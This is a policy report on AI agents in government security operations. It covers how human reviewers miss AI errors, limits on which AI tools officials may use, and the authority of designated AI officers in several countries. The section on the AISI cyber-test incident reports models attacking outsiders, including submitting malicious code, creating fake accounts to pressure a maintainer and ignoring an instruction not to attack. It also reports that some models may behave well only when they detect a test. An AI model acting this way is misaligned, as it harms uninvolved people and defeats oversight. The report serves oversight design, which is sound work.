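Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022) describes three Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Across them, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched group stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The participants in the third were civil servants, and they did not show this tendency. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities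 had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made them more cautious.

### Analysts in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates alerts. Researchers have watched SOC analysts use AI and asked them about it, but the main field study did not measure how many AI errors the analysts caught.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. In about 31% of the queries, the analysts asked for help with commands, typically what a command did, and in 22% they asked for help with writing. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. The analysts apparently wanted evidence from GPT-4 and made the decisions themselves.

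That restraint may be partly due to the set-up. The model had no access to the company's internal systems, and the analysts could not give it confidential data, so it could not investigate an alert. The queries also date from May 2023 to March 2024, when the tool was a chat window that analysts opened when they chose to. The ministry's agent ranks every alert, so the ministry's analysts get a verdict without asking. Singh and colleagues had no data on whether decisions by the analysts they studied became faster or more accurate.

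*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for routine work such as reports but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. False alarms had long been the main complaint in these jobs, but as practitioners handed more work to AI, they worried more about missing attacks by relying on it too much. Many also felt that they had little choice about adopting it because of competitors. These findings are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements.

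### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The West Point experiment measured errors of commission. Errors of omission are the greater danger in sorting alerts, because nobody feels they are making a decision when they leave a low-ranked alert alone.

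Security work probably makes automation bias worse. Studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that complex tasks and time pressure, both common in analysts' work, can increase over-reliance. High accuracy can also increase it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If an agent is right 98% of the time, its reviewers learn to see checking as wasted effort because 98% of its outputs contain no error to catch.

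Of the reasons reviewers miss errors, fatigue is the one that security work most clearly worsens, because there are so many alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, reports that overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the tool's own severity scores. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

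Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts to approve an AI agent's actions, and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Some people switch review off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

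Selective acceptance means taking advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. For example, an analyst who thinks the old payroll server produces only false alarms is more likely to agree when the agent dismisses another one. This seems likely to matter in security, but the Dutch experiments concerned stereotypes about people, and the effect appeared in only one of the two samples tested for it.

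The evidence is thinnest for loss of skill. Green cites older research that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and let people's skills decline. This is a particular concern for security teams, because junior analysts learn on the routine alerts that an AI takes over first. Yet a small experiment suggests that AI help can also build skill. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people look for phishing emails or network intrusions with a language model's help. They raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions, and some of the learning carried over when they went back to working alone. But the study was about helping non-experts, who had little expertise to lose, so it is not evidence of what happens to experienced analysts.

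### What training and better screens can do

Giving reviewers more explanation has a poor record of helping them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, in which people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. With the standard display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, the person and agent together got 16 of 31 completed tasks wrong.

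The researchers then built a screen that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Samples of 12 are too small for precise estimates, but Green found the same pattern in earlier research, where explanations could make people trust wrong recommendations more. People who accepted a wrong answer from the browsing agent often said its process had looked reasonable.

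Asking reviewers to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's output has better support. Singh and colleagues note that techniques such as delaying the output can reduce over-reliance, but people may then ignore good advice. For the alerts it samples, the ministry could hide the agent's ranking until the analyst has read the log and entered their own ranking. This takes longer, so it suits a sample better than the whole queue.

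Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving a command that runs an ordinary-looking script authorises whatever the script contains. The reviewer cannot see those contents in the prompt. An analyst can judge an action more easily if the prompt states its effect and whether it can be undone, as in "disconnects the benefits website; reversible in five minutes". *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested how well 303 people noticed deceptive agents, and recommends warnings that interrupt people's work and checks that take little effort.

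The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets did well, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Early experience may matter more than a course, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that first experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. A trainer could therefore show each new analyst some of the agent's known mistakes in their first week. Accountability also helps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research that found less automation bias among people who expected to answer to others for their decisions.

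### Twelve errors removed, 49 added

A reviewer who catches most of an AI's errors can still make the results worse by overruling correct calls. Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 alerts and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrules 5% of the correct calls would miss 8 errors and add 49, leaving 57 alerts wrong. The reviewer's rates in this example are close to those of Yan's participants, though nobody has measured them for alert sorting in a ministry.

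The reviewer corrects 12 of the AI's 20 errors but wrongly overrules 49 of its 980 correct calls (5%), so the total number of errors rises from 20 to 57. Of the reviewer's 61 decisions to overrule the AI, 49 are wrong, or 80%. Correct calls outnumber errors 49 to 1, so wrongly overruling a small share of them adds more errors than the reviewer removes.

Whether this is a bad bargain depends on what each kind of error costs. If a wrong overrule costs one unit, the totals are:

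| Cost of one AI error | Total cost without review | Total cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20 | 57 |
| 4 units | 80 | 81 |
| 10 units | 200 | 129 |
| 100 units | 2,000 | 849 |

The benefits and harms of human review balance when an AI error does 49/12, or about 4.1, times as much harm as wrongly overruling the AI, not counting the reviewer's time.

Suppose most of the AI's errors are real attacks that it dismissed, and most wrong overrules send a harmless alert to a colleague who spends half an hour on it. The 49 wrong overrules then waste about 25 hours, while a single missed attack could take weeks to clean up, so review is clearly worthwhile. However, some of the 49 will dismiss real attacks that the AI had caught. If 40 of the AI's correct calls were real attacks, a reviewer who overrules 5% of everything would dismiss two of them.

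Review can do more harm than good when the agent proposes to isolate machines. A typical AI error is to disconnect a clerk's healthy laptop, while a reviewer who wrongly overrules the agent leaves an intruder connected. If a wrong overrule does ten times as much harm as an AI error, the total harm is 20 without review and 498 with it.

If the AI's error rate is *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct calls, review does more good than harm when an AI error is more than *w*(1 − *e*)/(*ce*) times as harmful as a wrong overrule. With a catch rate of 13.6%, as among Anthropic's testers, this threshold rises from about 4 to 18. If the catch rate stays at 60% but the reviewer wrongly overrules only 1% of correct calls, the threshold falls to about 0.8, so review does more good than harm even when both errors are equally harmful.

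Reviewing everything is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. If the AI made ten errors instead of 20, the reviewer would correct six errors and still introduce about 49, so the break-even ratio would double to about 8.

Improving the AI may achieve more than adding a reviewer. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI alert sorting on a benchmark that required the system to retrieve its own evidence. Missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete evidence. The researchers then required the system to state a conclusion, test it in a separate reasoning process and meet a higher standard of evidence before closing an alert. The share of attacks it missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. A human reviewer who caught 60% of the original misses would still have left 16% of attacks undetected. The benchmark is not a live network, and the researchers still recommend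 human review for high-impact decisions.

### The case for keeping reviewers

The best reply to the sceptics is that the same arithmetic counts against reviewing every alert, but not against reviewing only those most likely to contain errors. Suppose the ministry can pick out 100 of the 1,000 alerts, and those 100 contain half of the AI's errors. If the same reviewer checks only those, they remove six errors and add between four and five. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

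Picking out those alerts is hard if the AI is confident when it is wrong. Selecting by consequence is easier, because the ministry knows in advance which actions would do the most harm if they were mistaken, and few proposals involve them. Even Anthropic, which wants its users to stop approving routine commands, recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also provides field evidence from government that people can catch errors. It studied child welfare staff who sometimes saw wrongly calculated risk scores. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this result as an exception to most of the evidence. The staff could draw on other information about each family, but a security analyst who reads only the agent's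 summary has no other information to draw on.

Reviewers may also prevent misuse that error counts do not include. An official who wants the ministry's AI agent to search a colleague's files may not try if another person has to approve the request. The experiments above do not measure this effect, because their participants were looking for the AI's mistakes rather than a colleague's misconduct. The argument is plausible, and organizations have long required two signatures on large payments for the same reason.

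Finally, a reviewer gives the public and the courts someone to ask why a service went down. But this can become the scapegoating that Green describes, with a junior analyst blamed for a system that senior officials chose. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only appear to provide control. It suggests looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and whether they could change outcomes. The quality of overrides matters more than their number, because the 61 overrides by the reviewer in the calculation would look like healthy independence to anyone who did not check the results.

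### From the laboratory to a ministry

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), much of the research on overseeing AI consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes and Yan's participants in 11, and neither study tested people who were eight hours into a night shift.

Government analysts should do better than these volunteers in some respects, because they know their own network, can telephone the user of a suspicious laptop and have a real system to protect. But the errors they need to catch are rarer, their sessions are longer, and a junior analyst may hesitate to overrule a system that senior officials bought. It is hard to say whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. Analysts' attention seems likely to fall over a long series of prompts too, since this fits what practitioners report from their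 own work, but the exact rates will almost certainly differ.

The ministry would have to measure how often its own analysts catch errors, and the test with 20 planted isolation proposals a month gives only a rough answer. If the analysts reject 12 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 100 planted proposals and 60 rejections, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, but planting 100 at 20 a month takes five months, and the ministry may have replaced the AI agent by then.

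## Limits on which AI tools officials may use and what the tools may reach

The ministry can limit what its agent does without knowing how often its analysts catch errors. If the agent has no credentials (passwords or digital keys) for the payroll server, it cannot change that server's settings, even when the analyst on duty is too tired to catch a mistake.

Rules can limit which AI products officials use either by banning specific products or by listing approved ones. Officials may use a new chatbot under a ban until someone bans it, but under an approved list they must wait until someone approves it.

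Data limits determine what officials may enter into an AI product, for example published reports but not personnel files. Action limits determine what an AI system can reach and change. An organisation sets action limits by restricting the system's network connections and credentials, or by running it in an isolated test environment, as CERT-In reportedly does with Mythos.

A limit enforced by a machine can work even when no one notices an error, whereas human review depends on the reviewer noticing it. A web filter stops an official from opening a chatbot even if the official never read the circular banning it. An upload filter can stop a file marked "confidential", though it may miss the same text retyped without the marking. An agent without a server's credentials cannot log in to that server, whatever it has concluded from the logs. A written rule without technical enforcement relies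 on every official to remember and obey it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. This is another reason to prefer limits that do not depend on someone noticing a problem.

### From a ban on office devices to central contracts

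In November 2024, three members of India's upper house asked whether officials were sharing secret files through services such as WhatsApp and ChatGPT, and which orders allowed it. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Use of Applications and AI Tools for Official Purposes* (2024), minister of state Jitin Prasada cited the government's own email and file systems and its Manual of Office Procedure, which covers the handling of classified papers. He did not say whether any order permitted or forbade ChatGPT.

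Two months later, the finance ministry's Department of Expenditure gave an instruction on ChatGPT and DeepSeek in a note dated 29 January 2025. According to capage.in, the note advised that the use of AI tools on office devices "may be strictly avoided".

This rule is easy to follow because officials only need to know which device they are using. But it forbids harmless uses, such as shortening a public speech, and it does not cover personal phones, which the same officials could use to photograph confidential pages. As quoted, the note also includes no approved alternative for staff.

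In March 2025 the Ministry of Personnel told Parliament that there was no specific prohibition on AI tools in government departments (Kumar, 2025, *No bar on use of AI-based tools by depts*). It asked officials to use caution and protect confidential information. An individual ministry can still forbid its staff to use tools that the government as a whole allows. But in ministries with no rule of their own, officials had to use their own judgment about each document.

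The parliamentary committee that wants officers to keep the final decision proposed a more workable arrangement in 2026. Deccan Herald reports that the committee recommended that officials use AI tools under centrally approved agreements with the providers, with clear terms on data storage, processing and access. These terms could specify the country where the provider keeps the data and a deadline for deleting it, forbid the provider from training models on government text, and restrict which of its employees may read that text.

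A contract of this kind still lets the data leave the government. It gives a ministry grounds to sue if the provider breaks its promises, but it cannot undo a leak. A small ministry would also struggle to negotiate or check such terms by itself, which is a good argument for negotiating them centrally.

Pakistan has been more specific about data. Its National Cyber Emergency Response Team issued a handbook in September 2026 that allows officials to use only AI tools approved by their departments. According to The Express Tribune's *Public servants told not to feed sensitive data into AI* (2026), officials may not give public AI tools any of the following:

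- classified documents
- the content of government emails
- software source code
- citizens' personal information

They must also remove names and other sensitive details from prompts and files, and immediately report accidental disclosures to their IT or cybersecurity team. A quick report at least lets the team ask the provider to delete the text.

Pakistan's rules permit more than the Indian finance ministry's note, but they depend more on officials' judgment. An official has to recognise that a paragraph is sensitive, and deleting names may not be enough, because a phrase like "the only cardiologist in the district" still identifies someone. The newspaper describes no filter that would catch such a mistake.

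### The exemption at CISA

An organisation can also ban a tool and then make an exception for the wrong person. In January 2026 Politico, citing four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reported that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive files to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Gottumukkala was acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that defends US federal networks.

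DHS blocked ChatGPT for its employees when Gottumukkala arrived in May 2025, but he asked CISA's chief information officer for special access and got it, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. The files he uploaded to ChatGPT were not classified. Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT* reports that they were contracting documents marked "for official use only".

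CISA's director of public affairs confirmed to MeriTalk that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and said that the use was "short-term and limited". The agency said in a statement quoted by American Bazaar (2026) that he last used it in mid-July 2025 under a temporary exception. Cyber Security News dates the uploads to early August, so at least one date must be wrong.

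Neither statement, as quoted, confirms or denies the uploads. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to CISA about the case, but he cited Politico's report, so his letter is not independent confirmation. The claim that sensitive files reached ChatGPT still rests on the accounts of four unnamed officials.

If those officials are right, security sensors repeatedly flagged the uploads but did not stop them. By the time DHS reviewed whether the files' exposure had done any harm, an outside company had the files. The block on ChatGPT would have prevented the uploads, but CISA had lifted it for one person.

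### Whether bans push staff to unapproved tools

The main objection to bans is that officials who find chatbots useful will keep using them on their own phones, where their employer neither filters nor logs that use. If Gottumukkala had photographed the documents with a personal phone, the department's sensors would probably not have detected it.

Survey estimates of how many workers secretly use AI tools vary widely. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. Neither figure is specific to officials, who may be more cautious than other workers or have worse approved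 tools.

Blake (2026), in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*, describes a much larger survey, with more than 106,000 responses that US public-sector workers gave before taking a course. About half (51%) had never used generative AI, and 19% of those non-users were unsure whether they were allowed to use it at work. Unclear rules may therefore deter some legitimate use, but the survey does not measure how many officials use tools that their employers forbid. No public body appears to have published network logs from 2025 or 2026 that would provide this number.

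To show that a ban caused staff to use AI tools secretly, someone would have to compare the same staff before and after the ban, or similar offices with and without one. Even an accurate count of secret users would not establish the cause.

The objection is also easy to overstate. A ban can move some existing chatbot use out of sight, but it is unlikely to create new users. Suppose 400 of 1,000 officials would enter confidential text into a public chatbot without a ban, and a ban cuts this to 100, all on personal phones. The ban then reduces total harm unless each hidden user does at least four times as much harm as an open one. If 300 people carry on secretly, the threshold falls to about 1.3 times.

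Hidden use is probably worse, because nobody can find out what leaked or ask the provider to delete it. Nobody knows whether it is four times worse, but 1.3 times seems quite likely. So a ban that most people ignore could easily do more harm than good.

An approved tool should reduce secret use of other tools, since most officials presumably want help with a draft and do not care which company provides it. The objection is therefore strongest against a ban with no alternative, such as the one in the finance ministry's note, and weaker against an approved list that contains something useful.

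### A test with the internet left open

An AI agent can do damage even when everyone uses the approved tool and enters only permitted data. In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise, spread across ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

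In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) said in its October account that no real-world harm resulted.

The agents could do this without breaking through any barrier because AISI had deliberately given them open internet access, both to let them download tools and to match what a skilled human attacker can do. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. A barrier did separate the test machines from AISI's other systems, but no agent tried to cross it, so the incident does not show how strong it was.

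The misconduct began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff responded quickly, stopping every run within an hour of the alert, but for up to three days before that, the only obstacles had been strangers who became suspicious.

A clear instruction would have helped, but it would not have reliably prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with simulated responses and no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked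 in three of 25 samples.

Three failures in 25 samples is 12%, but with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction was also in the summary, and a model might follow it more reliably if it were in the user's original request. Even so, a 12% failure rate would be unacceptable for a control meant to block access.

Asking the model about its plans is not a safe substitute either. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked in situations where they stated, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people.

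Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause matters to anyone buying an agent, since a model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently on a live network.

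AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of providing it by default.

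### Isolation has a cost, and someone has to check it

Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts think sealing models off from the internet makes it harder to learn what they can do. This is a serious objection for AISI, which has to find out how dangerous a model could be in an attacker's hands. It matters much less to a ministry, which only needs to know whether an agent can do a few defined jobs on one network.

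Isolation can also fail without anyone knowing, as it did in the Anthropic tests where a connection left open let Claude models break into live systems. The company's first search of its records missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

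A tester could have found the open connection in a minute by trying to load an outside website from inside the test environment. This check is worth repeating after every change to the settings, because a partner or colleague may reopen a connection for a good reason and forget to close it.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. It recommends limiting permissions, using credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing the emergency shutdown, and it warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance covers only test environments, but the same precautions would suit the ministry's agent on live networks too.

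### Limits for the ministry's agent

For its agent, the ministry could start with these settings:

| Limit | Setting | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Staff use one approved agent under a central contract, and a web filter blocks public chatbots on office machines | An official photographs a file and uses a chatbot on a phone |
| Data | Software removes passwords and replaces staff names with codes before the agent reads a log | A job title or an unusual shift pattern identifies someone |
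| Action | The agent can read logs, disconnect laptops and prepare patches, but only an administrator's account can install a patch | The agent disconnects the wrong laptop |

Each person's code should stay the same across logs. Otherwise the agent could not link a login at three in the morning to the same person's copying of 4,000 files an hour later. The list that matches codes to names should be on a machine the agent cannot reach.

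The ministry also has to decide where to enforce the officer's signed rule, which lets the agent disconnect five laptops an hour for up to two hours each. If the rule is only in the agent's instructions, the agent might ignore it, as Mythos 5 sometimes ignored the instruction not to attack. It would be better to enforce the rule in the separate system that carries out the disconnections.

The cap lets the ministry calculate the worst case. If an attacker misleads the agent from 6 p.m. until 9 a.m. and nobody notices, the agent can make at most 75 disconnections in those 15 hours. Because each laptop is reconnected after two hours, no more than ten are off at any moment. If an officer also lets the agent take exposed servers offline at night, that permission needs its own list of servers and its own cap.

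The cap does not prevent leaks, such as a confidential summary ending up in a contractor's repair ticket. The ministry can prevent such leaks by giving the agent no way to write to anything outsiders can read.

The same applies to the internet. The agent needs new patches and security notices, but a separate machine can download those and pass them to it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the ministry has to leave one connection open, and everything the agent reads may travel over it. The provider's terms on storage, processing and access then matter as much as the firewall. Running the model on the ministry's own machines would remove the need for that connection, but the ministry might have to use a less capable model.

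A senior official will eventually want an exemption, as Gottumukkala did. The ministry could unblock a chatbot for that person until a fixed date but leave the upload filter on, so that it would still stop a file marked "confidential", even if the minister sent it.

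## Nodal officers, Chief AI Officers and other designated officials

When a senior official asks for an exemption, or the agent starts disconnecting healthy machines, someone in the ministry needs the power to decide what happens next. Governments usually prepare for this by naming an officer, but a title like "nodal officer" or "Chief AI Officer" can cover four different functions:

- A contact receives warnings, letters and questions on a subject and passes them on.
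- A coordinator gets several teams or departments to do their parts, often by persuasion.
- A decision-maker can approve a use of AI or stop it.
- An accountable official has to answer for the results, including the results of other people's decisions.

Suppose CERT-In warns the ministry that attackers are planting log entries to mislead AI agents. The contact forwards the warning, and the coordinator calls the network team and the supplier of the ministry's AI agent. The decision-maker suspends the rule that lets the agent disconnect laptops. If a public website goes down anyway, the accountable official explains why to the minister. One person can fill all four roles, but if the ministry has named only a contact, nobody has the power to suspend the rule.

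### The Indian nodal officer

Indian departments normally appoint nodal officers by memorandum. The Department of Expenditure, which told its staff to avoid ChatGPT, issued *Change of nomination of Nodal Officer for 'Gov.in' related activities* (2025) to name a joint secretary as nodal officer for matters concerning Gov.in, the internet domain of Indian government bodies. The joint secretary replaces an officer who has moved to another post. The memorandum gives the new officer's contact details but does not list any tasks, powers or deadlines.

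The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Nomination/Change of Nomination of Nodal Officer for the 'Gov.In' related activities* (2025) is slightly more informative because it describes the task as "coordinating and facilitating". Both officers are joint secretaries, a senior rank, so they can probably get things done, but their authority comes from their main jobs. The same nomination would give a junior official little authority.

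The word "nodal" also applies to much more senior posts. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), India's national cybersecurity coordinator has been the nodal point of contact for cybersecurity across ministries since September 2024, and provides them with overall coordination and strategic direction.

No central order appears to require every Indian ministry to name a nodal officer specifically for AI. The nearest example is a July 2021 memorandum, *National Programme on Artificial Intelligence (NPAI)*, from DIPAM, the finance ministry department that manages the government's shareholdings. Responding to a letter from the IT ministry about the programme, DIPAM nominated a deputy secretary as its Chief Data Officer and asked the officer to take "necessary action" on the letter.

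Rajasthan's state AI policy directs each department to identify uses for AI in its work and appoint an AI nodal officer, according to The Week's *Rajasthan govt launches AI policy for ethical practical use* (2026). Lokmat Times' *Rajasthan Cabinet approves AI-ML Policy 2026; push for ethical AI* describes the officer's role as "implementation and coordination".

The Government of Goa's *(Draft) Goa Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026* (2026) has the most detailed clause on designated officers. Each department would designate a senior officer to coordinate its adoption of AI, send an annual adoption plan to the state's IT department and ensure that all the department's AI systems comply with the policy. The clause does not give the officer power to stop a system that fails to comply. Hindustan Times' *Goa launches AI Policy 2026* (2026) reports that Goa launched its policy in October 2026,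 but this paragraph describes the draft.

These are state policies, so they do not bind a central ministry. If the central government adopted the parliamentary committee's proposal for "designated human officers", it would have to decide whether to give those officers more power than a typical nodal officer has.

### The security contact that CERT-In requires

CERT-In's 2022 Directions legally require government organisations to designate a point of contact to receive the agency's information requests and orders. An organisation can comply by naming someone who only passes messages on.

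Under CERT-In's guidelines for government entities, senior management should nominate a CISO and give CERT-In that person's details as the point of contact. The CISO should have a dedicated team that monitors the network, responds to alerts, handles incidents and enforces security policies. This team should be separate from the organisation's IT staff. The separation is useful because IT staff are under pressure to keep the network available, while the security team sometimes needs to disconnect part of it.

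CERT-In only "expected" government bodies to follow these guidelines, but the same document says departments must comply with an annexed set of rules for central government CISOs and employees. A ministry therefore has good reason to treat the CISO as a required post, although the binding 2022 duty covers only a point of contact.

The CISO is the obvious person to supervise the ministry's agent, because the agent does much of what CERT-In assigns to the CISO's team. But CERT-In leaves responsibility for protecting systems with the government body that owns them, and its AI audit guidelines of November 2026 similarly call for "organisational accountability", as Aryan reports. The ministry therefore still has to decide which official will act for it, including at night.

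### The US Chief AI Officer

The US post has more formal authority. OMB gave the head of each agency 60 days from 3 April 2025 to keep or name a Chief AI Officer. In the largest agencies, the officer must hold a senior executive rank or its equivalent. In other agencies, the officer must be at least Grade 14 on the 15-grade main federal pay scale. An agency must tell OMB within 30 days if the officer changes or the post falls vacant.

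Chief AI Officers coordinate AI policy, advise the head of the agency and represent it on outside bodies. They also have powers that are relevant to the ministry's example. They can waive a required safeguard for high-impact AI, but they cannot delegate this power. They can approve a small pilot without the full set of safeguards. They can also overrule a colleague's decision that a system is not high-impact and bring the system under the rules.

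Other officials usually accept the risk of a particular use. OMB wants agencies to let trained officials do so at the "lowest appropriate level", which could mean the head of a network team. OMB does not specify who orders a noncompliant high-impact system to be stopped. A Chief AI Officer can force a decision by revoking a system's waiver, which would make it noncompliant, but this is a slow way to stop an agent that is disconnecting servers.

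The White House, in a fact sheet announcing the memorandum and quoted by MeriTalk, redefined Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy." But the memorandum, which agencies have to follow, still requires these officers to oversee compliance with the risk rules and set up independent reviews of high-impact uses. The fact sheet may nevertheless influence how officers divide their time, because it shows which parts of the job the White House wants to hear about.

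Federal chief information security officers (CISOs) have a firmer legal basis than Chief AI Officers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires each agency to have a senior information security officer whose primary duty is information security, while no comparable law protects the Chief AI Officer's post.

### Australia and Canada

Australia's rules used to limit the role of its AI officials explicitly. Version 1.1 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* told agencies to name accountable officials (AOs) to implement the government's AI policy, but added: "The policy does not make AOs responsible for the agency's AI use cases". An agency could therefore have an accountable official but nobody responsible for a faulty system, unless it chose to add that duty.

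The Digital Transformation Agency's current *Standard for accountability*, which supports the version of the policy that took effect on 15 December 2025, no longer contains that sentence. The accountable official still implements the policy and serves as the agency's contact. Each AI use covered by the policy now also needs an "accountable use case owner", who must assess its impact, monitor it and repeat the assessment when necessary. The agency records the owner's name and email address in a register, which it shares with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

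This is an improvement because an auditor can find out who was supposed to be watching a particular system. Responsibility can still be unclear, since agencies may split ownership between business and technology teams, and owners may delegate their tasks. The Digital Transformation Agency says that a system owner and an executive sponsor share responsibility for safe use in its own arrangement. If an AI agent disconnected a healthy server there, each could reasonably expect the other to deal with it.

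Australian officials must also notify the Digital Transformation Agency when their agency decides to deploy a high-risk use. Under the standard, this notice "is not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case," and the decision stays with the deploying agency.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* recommends that departments' existing chief data officers lead on AI adoption, governance and policy, because AI depends on data. Chief information officers remain responsible for the strategic management of IT, information and data, and departments have to consult their privacy and security teams. An AI agent on a government network could therefore involve four offices, and the guide does not specify which of them can stop it.

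The main posts compare as follows:

| Post | Contact | Coordinates | Approves or stops a use | Answers for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian nodal officer for Gov.in | Yes | Yes, in the home ministry's version | No power given | No duty given |
| CISO of an Indian government body | Yes, for CERT-In | Yes, on security | Enforces security policy, with no explicit power over AI | The body that owns the systems remains responsible |
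| AI nodal officer in Goa's draft | For the state's IT department | Yes | Must ensure compliance, with no explicit power to stop a use | For compliance with the policy |
| US Chief AI Officer | Yes | Yes | Grants waivers, approves pilots and can declare a use high-impact | Shared with the officials who accept the risk |
| Australian accountable official | Yes | Yes | Reports high-risk uses but does not block them | For implementing the policy |
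| Australian use case owner | No | Within one use | No explicit power to stop it | For assessing and monitoring the use |
| Canadian chief data officer | Not specified | Recommended lead | No power given | Not specified |

### Promoting and policing the same agent

Suppose the ministry follows Goa's draft and makes one officer responsible for both adopting AI and keeping it within the rules. In the annual plan, the officer promises that the agent will handle 90% of alerts by March. In January, an analyst finds that the agent has been dismissing real attacks. Reporting the fault would help the officer keep the agent within the rules, but it would also make the adoption effort look like a failure.

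The US Chief AI Officer has the same conflict. OMB reduces it by requiring someone in the agency who did not help develop a high-impact system to review its impact assessment. The reviewer's comments must go to the person who accepts the risk. This makes it harder to hide a problem before deployment, but it helps less later, once the officer has told colleagues that the project is a success.

There is a reasonable case for combining the two jobs, because teams tend to involve a colleague who helps them get software approved and may hide their plans from one who can only refuse. An officer who promotes AI may therefore learn about a risky use much earlier than one who only enforces the rules. The ministry could keep this advantage by letting the AI officer promote the agent while the CISO decides whether it is safe enough to stay connected. The CISO would need direct access to the ministry's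 top official, or the AI officer could win every argument about deadlines.

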